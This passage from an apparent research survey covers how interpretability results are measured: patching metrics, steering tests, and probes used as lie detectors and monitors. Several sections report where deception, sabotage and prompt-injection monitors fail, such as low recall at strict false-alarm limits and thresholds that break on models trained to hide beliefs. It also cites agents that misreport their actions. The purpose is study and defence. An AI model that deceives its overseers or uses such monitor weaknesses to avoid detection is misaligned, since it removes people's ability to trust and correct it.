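Suppose a clean prompt makes a model write "Mary because she was thirsty" and the corrupted prompt makes it write "John because he was thirsty". When the model predicts the name, the inputs to the two runs differ only in what the researcher changed. When it predicts "she" or "he", the inputs also differ in the name the model has just written. A patch could then change the pronoun directly, or only by changing the name. Stopping after the name avoids this complication.

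The logit difference compares a one-token answer with an obvious wrong alternative, such as "Mary" with "John", but an explanation of why the sky is blue has no single wrong counterpart. The model also uses every connection again for each token it writes. Wu and Barez study a version of Llama with 386,713 connections, so a ten-token answer would use connections almost 3.9 million times, and the same connection might have a different effect each time.

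The clean and corrupted prompts also have to line up position by position. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If another landmark takes two, every later word in that prompt sits two positions earlier. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) label spans of tokens that play the same part in each prompt, such as the subject of the sentence, and match those spans instead of the positions. The prompts can then differ in length, but the restriction on the length of the answer remains.

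### What the rule leaves out

Names that the tokenizer splits drop out first, and these tend to be rarer. Scoring only the first piece of a split name would allow them to be included, but if "Marianne" and "Mariah" both begin with the piece "Mari", they would get the same score.

For arithmetic, the limit depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number up to 999, and Wu and Barez keep all their answers below 1,000. One of their problems is 41 + 260 + 303 + 48 + 87 = 739. If the answer were 1,739, the tokenizer would split it into "173" and "9", and a score on the first token would treat 1,732 as equally correct. Gemma models use one token per digit, so if each answer had to be a single token, they could only be tested on sums up to 9. Two studies of "addition" may therefore cover very different problems.

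Single-token metrics also work poorly when an answer has several valid phrasings. A model asked how many eggs are in a carton might write "12", "twelve" or "a dozen", and a logit difference between "12" and "10" leaves out the other two. Researchers can add up the probabilities of the alternatives if there are only a few, but explanations, summaries and computer programs have far too many valid versions for this.

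Multiple-choice questions are the usual way to study harder material with one answer token. Wu and Barez show a model a medical question about a man with sarcoidosis and leg pain, and look for the connections behind its answer, "A". They score a circuit 1 if it has the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 if it misses by at least the difference between the model's results on the original and the corrupted question. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, circuits with 5,000 connections averaged about 0.6.

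That is a small part of the model for a hard question, but the method favours high scores because it builds one circuit from the question and nine from paraphrases, then keeps whichever scores best on the question itself. Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2. The score also measures only the choice between four letters, so the circuit might have little to do with what the model would write if a doctor asked it to explain the diagnosis.

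Experiments that measure a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question can find different mechanisms depending on how they corrupt the question. Wu and Barez replace everything before the options with "Which is the most possible answer?", so patching picks out connections that relate the question to its options. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark had instead changed the labels from letters to numbers, and according to Wu and Barez, circuits found that way mainly contain connections for matching labels. Only the first method is therefore much use for studying how the model knows which option is right.

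### Which prompts survive the filter

Filtering for correct answers narrows the set of prompts further. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between two versions of a multiple-choice question that put the right answer under different letters, and they used only questions the model answered correctly in both versions.

An invented example shows how strongly such a filter favours questions the model knows. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of the questions and picks the right letter 95 per cent of the time on those. It guesses on the other half and is right 25 per cent of the time. If its answers to the two versions are independent, 90 per cent of the known questions pass the filter but only 6 per cent of the guessed ones do. The model's overall accuracy is 60 per cent, but it knows the answer to about 94 per cent of the questions that pass.

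This suits Wiegreffe and colleagues, who want to know how a model picks the right letter when it can. A model that always answers "B" is never right in both versions, so the filter removes it completely.

The letter format can itself cause failures. Wiegreffe and colleagues told models that corn is yellow and then asked what colour corn is. Every model wrote the right colour every time, but some did badly when they had to answer with the letter next to that colour. A researcher who excluded those models for failing the task would be excluding them because of how they handle letters.

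Selecting prompts for a strong effect works similarly. To study gender bias, Wu and Barez started with 986 prompts such as "The doctor said that". They kept the 50 on which GPT-2 small gave the stereotypical pronoun a probability at least 0.5 higher than the other pronoun, then narrowed these to the 32 for which they could find a circuit scoring above 0.8. Their main comparison therefore uses about 3 per cent of the original prompts, the ones on which the model was most biased and easiest to explain.

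### Circuits for longer answers

Sun (2025) proposes two ways to score an answer of several tokens. Let t₁ to tₙ be the tokens of the answer, P the original model's distribution and Q the distribution after an intervention. Next-token patching adds up one KL divergence per position:

KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σ KL(P(tᵢ | correct tokens so far) ‖ Q(tᵢ | correct tokens so far)), for i from 2 to n.

Joint-token patching compares the two distributions over complete answers:

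KL(P(t₁ … tₙ) ‖ Q(t₁ … tₙ)).

The first is easy to calculate because the researcher supplies the correct tokens and needs only one distribution per position. The second needs the distributions after every beginning the original model might write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token answer has 50,000 possible beginnings and a three-token answer has 2.5 billion, so in practice the researcher has to estimate the second from a sample.

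If the original model assigns probability 1 to the correct answer, the two scores are equal, because only the correct beginning has any weight. They differ when the model often starts its answer differently. Next-token patching then measures how the model would continue text it might not have written.

Summing the KL divergence over positions also shows how small effects accumulate. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the original model is certain of each, and an ablation lowers the probability of each correct token to 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.105 at each position and 1.05 in total. On a test of the first token alone, the ablated model would still be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would write the whole answer correctly only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

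Sun used next-token patching on addition in Gemma-2-2B, with numbers of one to eight digits, and scored every connection separately for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings fell into about five groups. In particular, the model tended to use different connections when the longer number came first than when it came second. Its accuracy on complete written answers also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

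The number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. With a minimum correlation of 0.6 there were about five groups, and with 0.4 there was only one. But the difference in accuracy does not depend on this threshold, and an experiment limited to one-digit answers could not have shown it.

For open-ended text, which has no single correct answer, Sun uses the model's own response as the target. The corrupted run replaces the response with padding tokens, so the patches show which components the model needs to reproduce that response.

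Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, study the text a model writes before its answer. They give a small Qwen model arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, an example in the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning, while in the corrupted run it answers at once. For each reasoning token and each attention head, they copy the head's output at that token from the clean run into the corrupted run, at the position just after "The answer is".

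Dura and colleagues analysed 32 problems. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching a selected set of heads together moved the output towards that of the clean run, while patching in random activations did not. The method takes about 30 seconds per reasoning token, or around 25 minutes for 50 tokens.

Their method takes activations from many written tokens but scores each patch only on the one token after "The answer is". The patches can therefore show which parts of the reasoning help produce the final number, but not why the model wrote those steps. Finding that out would require scoring the steps themselves.

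### The first token and the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the letter with the highest probability as the first token to the answer in the text the model wrote. A trained classifier labelled the written answers to opinion questions and agreed with human labels 99 per cent of the time.

On 414 questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Many disagreements occurred when the model refused to answer, which the first token often did not show. The table gives the results on MMLU.

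| Model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The two methods differ much less in accuracy than in the individual answers they give. Mistral 7B v0.1 has almost the same accuracy by both methods, but its answers differ on about one question in seven. This matters more for interpretability than for a leaderboard, because a leaderboard depends only on total accuracy, while a patching experiment is meant to explain the answer to each prompt.

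The prompt's format also affected first tokens more than written answers. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first token favoured "C" about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers were also more consistent when the options changed order. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), likewise found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its text, where both were about equally robust.

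These models are now old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger Llama models. But newer models can still start an answer with something other than a letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the option letters. They then repeated the test with the model's reply already begun with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The last two columns below show the results without and with this opening.

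| Model, on MMLU | Accuracy when only the letters compete, no opening | Top token is a letter | Top token is the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 9.5% → 99.3% | 6.4% → 64.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 85.9% → 97.0% | 61.7% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 27.6% → 61.9% | 21.6% → 40.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 10.7% → 41.2% | 8.9% → 37.0% |

Without the opening, Llama ranks the correct letter above the other three on 63 per cent of questions, but it would begin its reply with one of the four letters on fewer than 10 per cent. The letters' logits contain information about the right answer, but they don't show what the first word of the reply would be. This is the problem of the third token again, here on a real task and for most of the prompts.

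A letter at the start can mislead too, since a reply that begins with "A" might continue "A possible answer could be C". The fixed opening reduces both problems and makes first-token accuracy similar to the accuracy of freely written answers. Cappelletti and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening gets the model to give the answer it would have written freely. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, because two methods with nearly equal accuracy often gave different answers in the earlier study. The opening also stops the model from reasoning before it answers. It worked much less well for Phi-4 than for Llama.

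The first token of a long solution may have little effect on whether the solution is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to maths problems with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave nearly all of the probability to one first token, yet it solved the problems almost as often with any of the others. In the base version, however, accuracy fell from 70.0 per cent with the most probable token to 55.3 per cent with the twentieth. The logit difference between two opening words can therefore be large even when the choice between them barely affects whether the model solves the problem.

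### Sentences the model would not have written

Scoring whole sentences avoids the dependence on the first token, but the researcher still chooses the sentences. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models use the right pronoun for a person. In one method, they put each pronoun into a sentence and checked which version the model assigned the highest probability. In the other, they let the model continue the text and checked the first pronoun it wrote. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2 per cent of the test cases.

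How well the models' forced choices agreed with their writing depended on where the sentences came from. Subramonian and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 with sentences from a hand-written template, and from 0.40 to 0.76 with sentences the models had written themselves. The low template scores are partly due to some models getting nearly every case right, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the difference suggests that a forced choice predicts a model's writing better when it is made within a sentence the model would plausibly write.

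Two of the researchers read 2,400 of the continuations and found that models often avoided pronouns altogether by repeating the person's name, which the forced choice did not allow. The automatic check of the text also missed wrong pronouns later in the continuation and sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else.

### Steering in forced choices and in free text

Steering replaces an activation x with

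x′ = x + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α the strength. A common choice for v is the mean activation on examples that show the intended behaviour minus the mean on examples that do not. The purpose is nearly always to change what the model writes, but many tests have used a forced choice between two answer letters, because that gives a logit difference.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined such tests prompt by prompt in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each prompt, they plotted the logit difference against the strength α and used the slope to measure how steerable the prompt was. The slopes varied widely, and on some prompts the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. An average can hide this, since slopes of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 on three prompts average 1. The researchers traced part of the variation to irrelevant features of the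 format, such as which letter stood for the desired answer. For some behaviours, the vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected to forced-choice tests. They argued that tests should resemble the open-ended text in which people would use steering, and should account for how likely the model is to produce each continuation. When they tested two steering methods this way on behaviours including truthfulness, some interventions worked less well than earlier reports had suggested.

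Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured token probabilities and written text in the same framework. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", which a model could reasonably complete with many different topics. They then intervened on the feature for a topic and used three measures:

- the probability of tokens related to the topic
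- the share of written texts in which the topic appeared
- the coherence of the text, as judged by another language model, including its grammar and whether it still answered the prompt

Bhalla and colleagues found that, in four models, the interventions often made the text less coherent, and that asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Measuring the probability of one token could not have shown this. They deliberately chose easy conditions and regard their results as a kind of upper limit on how well the methods work.

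AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, reached a similar conclusion. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed a concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. Prompting averaged about 0.9. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many separate features) averaged less than 0.2.

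### From a pile of texts to a judged win rate

For a judged win rate, the model answers each prompt twice, for example with and without steering, and the judge picks the better text instead of rating each one. If the steered text wins W times, loses L times and ties T times, the usual formula is

judged win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T).

Suppose steering wins on 40 of 100 prompts, loses on 30 and ties on 30. The formula counts each tie as half a win and gives 55 per cent. Leaving out the ties gives 57 per cent, and counting them as failures to win gives 40 per cent, so the same judgements can put steering above or below one half. The standard error of the 55 per cent is about 4 points, so that result is also compatible with no real preference. A careful test also shows each pair to the judge in both orders, because model judges tend to favour a text for its position.

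A judge's preference for longer text is harder to deal with. Suppose steering has no effect on the behaviour but makes the text longer on 80 of 100 prompts and shorter on the other 20, and the judge prefers the longer text 65 per cent of the time. The steered model then wins 59 per cent of the comparisons (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35).

This bias can be very large. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) compared one of OpenAI's models with itself under different prompts. Asking it to be concise lowered its judged win rate from 50 to about 23 per cent, and asking for more detail raised it to about 64 per cent. Using a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred at equal length narrowed the range to 42 to 52 per cent. That correction is less suitable if the steering is meant to change the length.

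### Why a logit shift and a judge can disagree

A real shift in a model's preference between two tokens can still be too small to change the text it writes. Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features in the best circuit they had found for each of their 32 biased prompts. This reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 on the logit scale. But the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" began at 0.54 and shrank by only 0.06, so the model would still have written the same pronoun on most of these prompts.

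Conversely, a small effect at each token can add up to a large effect over a long text. Suppose steering raises the probability of a topic word from 0.1 to 1 per cent at each position. The word remains very unlikely at any one position, so a test of the top token would show no change. But over 200 tokens, the chance that the word appears at least once rises from 18 to 87 per cent, if the positions are independent. A judge looking for the topic would notice a large difference.

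Strong steering can also raise the probability of the intended words so much that the model repeats them. The logit difference then keeps improving while the text becomes useless. A judge asked which reply is better may prefer the unsteered text for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, such as a factual error in the steered text. A judged win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the judge was asked. Like the win rate over pairs of tokens, it also ignores how large each difference was.

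### The case for one-token tasks

Biologists study fruit flies partly because they are easy to control, and one-token tasks have the same appeal. A model writes even a long text one token at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

A model uses the same components and weights for every token it writes. A head that copies names after "gave a drink to" is also available when the model writes a story, and a researcher who cannot explain one token has little chance of explaining 500. Studying a single token also makes controls possible, such as Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour task, which separated knowing an answer from finding the letter that labels it.

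This is a good reason to begin with one token, but it doesn't establish that the head has the same effect in a story, where the earlier text is different and the model wrote much of it. Whether the finding carries over depends on how closely the scored token is tied to the rest of the answer, which researchers can partly control.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* handles this problem well. In the study, a model rates its confidence in an answer on a scale of phrases. On a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", both ends would start with the same token, so the researchers rewrote the scale to make every phrase start with a different token. The first token then determined which phrase the model would write.

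They then hid the model's answer from it by replacing the answer's activations with averages. The stated confidence fell to the lowest level, the logit difference fell to almost zero, and the first token changed on every trial. Restoring the activation at the line break after the answer partly reversed all three changes. The scale partly guarantees that the first token and the stated confidence agree, but it does not guarantee that the logit difference will change with them. They tested only answers in which the model had been highly confident, and they prompted the model not to reason first.

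## Are probe results fragile in the same way?

A probe only reads a model's activations, so its results don't depend on corrupted prompts or replacement values. But researchers have to choose prompts both to train the probe and to test it. A good score may reflect something the probe learned in training rather than anything the language model represents. Researchers noticed this problem several years before they began to use probes as lie detectors.

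### Nearly equal accuracies

In a typical probing study of the late 2010s, researchers trained a classifier, called a probe, to label each word's part of speech using only a language model's activations. They took high accuracy as a sign that the model represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected that a probe could instead score well by recognising each word and memorising its label.

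They measured this with control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. The researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows three probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

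| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large MLP learns random labels nearly as well. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, although its success on random labels doesn't prove that it memorised the real ones too.

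Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify which word is present, which would help a probe that memorises.

### Counting the bits

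Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send every word's label to someone who already has the activations. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

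Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the two of them have to build one as they go:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1 per cent of the words without any probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with larger and larger blocks.

The description length is the total number of bits sent. It is shorter when the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorise the labels word by word. For ELMo's first layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones took 515, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. The accuracies were much closer, at 97.5 per cent for the real labels and 91.9 per cent for the random ones.

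Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed for training the probe, accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another seed it was 97.38 and 97.48, so the better layer changed. The test set had 56,684 words, so a gap of 0.1 points is only about 57 words. The two layers' description lengths stayed clearly apart across all five seeds.

But a stable measure doesn't necessarily show which layer is better. Layer 1 is better by description length, at 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2. Layer 2 is better by selectivity calculated from Voita and Titov's accuracies, at 7.9 against 5.6 for layer 1. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the real labels, while selectivity also accounts for how easily it learns arbitrary ones. A researcher has to decide which of these matters before a more precise measurement can help.

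### Two probes with the same AUROC

Many current probes are meant to detect whether a model is lying or about to misbehave, and researchers usually compare them by AUROC. Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest examples that score above the threshold, and recall is the share of deceptive examples that do. The false-positive rate has to be low because deception is presumably rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent gives about ten false alarms for every deceptive response.

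AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which no one would use. Here are two invented probes:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| How the scores are ordered | 5% of honest responses score above every deceptive one, and the rest score below every deceptive one | Half of the deceptive responses score above every honest one, and the other half score above 90% of honest ones |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
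| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 0% | 50% |

Probe A is useless at this false-positive rate because its few mistakes are all at the top of the ranking, where the threshold has to go.

Real probes show similar gaps. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and checked the agents' reports against what the agents had done. They then fed the transcripts to a second model and trained probes on its activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases at a 2 per cent false-positive rate and only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Those percentages match 21 and 7 cases out of 37, so the test may have included only a few dozen deceptive cases.

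In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set the thresholds on separate data before testing, as a real operator would have to. The monitors in the first two rows of the table combined activations with visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall with a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% |
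| The agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | 0.922 | 0 of 38 |

The last row also reflects how Gao counted false alarms. The agent tried each task ten times, and a task counted towards the 5 per cent limit if any safe attempt at it raised an alarm. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the attempts were independent, 40 per cent of tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The threshold therefore had to keep the false alarm rate per attempt well below 5 per cent. With 38 cases, the true recall could be as high as 9 per cent.

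AUROC can also make probes look less useful than they are. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes that detect sabotage with a language model that monitored the same agents. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps that came after the sabotage began than the monitor did. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points for the largest Qwen agent. The AUROCs of the probes and the monitor were closer together.

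AUROC is still a reasonable choice for some questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main score because the study is about how well a model's activations separate different kinds of lie, and it leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. Its AUROC results support a conclusion about what the activations contain, but not about whether a probe would work as an alarm.

### How many honest examples does a threshold need?

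If a test set has 50 honest examples, each false alarm adds 2 percentage points to the measured false-positive rate, so the rate can't be exactly 1 per cent. A researcher who reports recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate has either set the threshold above every honest example's score or interpolated between the results at 0 and 2 per cent. Even with no false alarms in 50 examples, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent, using the same Wilson interval as before.

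Gao uses a standard result to work out how many honest examples are enough. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent honest examples. The true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α only if none of the m examples came from the top α of honest scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below δ,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With δ at 0.05, the formula requires at least 29 honest examples to limit false alarms to 10 per cent, 59 for 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent examples, so the method set no threshold even for the 10 per cent limit. Having enough examples guarantees the limit on false alarms, but not that the probe catches anything.

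Probe results also depend on how researchers calculate the threshold. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by following the released code, which differed from the method described in the 2025 paper. The paper described averaging the probe's scores over each response and setting the threshold so that 1 per cent of the harmless responses exceeded it. The code instead pooled the scores of all tokens from all responses and took their 99th percentile. With the method as described, the same probe's recall on the same role-playing test responses fell to 73.2 per cent. One possible reason is that pooling gives a short response little weight, so a few short harmless responses with high averages would barely affect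 the threshold.

A threshold that works on one kind of data can also fail on another. Cooney and colleagues set probe thresholds on ordinary harmless responses. They then tested the probes on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user was female, and compared the results with those for the original models when prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

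| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On trained lies, the two probes rank the answers equally well. But with their existing thresholds, one is hardly better than guessing and the other is somewhat useful. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing it would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

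### The instructions used in training

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each instruction, the researchers insert the same statement as the model's own reply, and they train the probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

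In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens the probe used, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
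| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but compared only three layers in Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model. A wider range of layers might have accounted for a larger share. They also scored the probes on few responses, 25 honest and 25 deceptive from each of three datasets. An AUROC of 0.70 on 50 responses has a standard error of about 0.07. Training 2,000 probes doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they were all scored on the same responses.

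The effect of the instructions was still very large on some tests. On a test from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which means the probe tended to rank honest answers above lies. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised it to 0.697. On a test where the model had to mislead someone in a game, the original instructions already gave 0.984 and the best alternative gave 0.985. A researcher who ran only the second test would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

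Over ten tests, the original probe averaged 0.689 and the best single replacement 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each test gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results, which favours probes that scored well by chance. To check for this, they split each test in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. The matches between instructions and tests are therefore partly real, although more than half of the time another probe did better on the second half.

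The wording of a follow-up question can also affect probe accuracy. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on a model's answer to "did you lie?" and to two similar questions about honesty and truthfulness. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the first question and 0.79 for the other two. The differences for individual models were larger and went in both directions. Asking whether the answer was truthful instead lowered balanced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised it from 0.70 to 0.79 for Gemma 2 9B.

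### Probes that track something other than lying

A probe can use anything that differs between its honest and deceptive training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from the character. A probe could pass by detecting the instruction to play a character, so in a second version the researchers placed both answers after that instruction.

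They also built tests in which truth conflicts with one other property at a time. In the test for obedience, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | Truth against obedience |
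|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill's method) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes score well in the first column, but two of them fall below chance when the instruction no longer reveals the answer. The probe with by far the most training data scores about the same after that change, but it gets the obedience test almost completely backwards. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because its training data didn't separate being honest from following instructions.

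The new mixture separates them. It consists of simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, and includes questions the model has been told to answer incorrectly. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with that problem in mind. The result with the characters is stronger evidence, since no characters appeared in training. The researchers expect other misleading properties to remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three single-property tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

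With some training sets, it is impossible to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or predicts the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only in contexts where the model will answer correctly. Both kinds of probe fit such data equally well, however many examples there are. Their outputs differ only when the model gives a wrong answer, which is when a lie detector has to work.

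The labels in these tests are also open to dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, so they count a probe as wrong if it follows the flat-earther's beliefs, though someone testing whether the model stays in character might count it as right. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A lie detector that doesn't flag a false sentence has not necessarily failed if the model has only learned to repeat that sentence.

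### Seeds and architectures

The random seed that changed which layer did better in 2020 had a small effect in absolute terms, and it mattered because the two layers were so close. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the seed with that of the probe's architecture, which is how it combines information from many tokens. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds on a set of public classification tasks. The best seed's AUROC was on average 0.011 higher than the median seed's, while the best architecture's was 0.109 higher than the worst's.

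Both figures need adjustment. The researchers picked the best seed by its test score, so someone who had to choose a seed in advance would gain less than 0.011. The worst architecture was a linear probe trained with settings meant for much larger probes. A standard linear classifier from earlier work had a median AUROC of 0.944 on these tasks, compared with 0.975 for the best architectures. With that baseline, the gap is about 0.03, or three times the effect of the seed rather than ten.

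The main task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The choice of probe architecture mattered mostly because the training data didn't cover long prompts. The linear probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts. A probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens missed 9 per cent of the short attacks and 3 per cent of those in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request in hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, and a test on short prompts would not have revealed this.

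Some parts of the test were also small. The false-positive rates for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. Two of the probes have rates of 3.3 and 6.6 per cent, a difference of two conversations.

### When a handful of examples is enough

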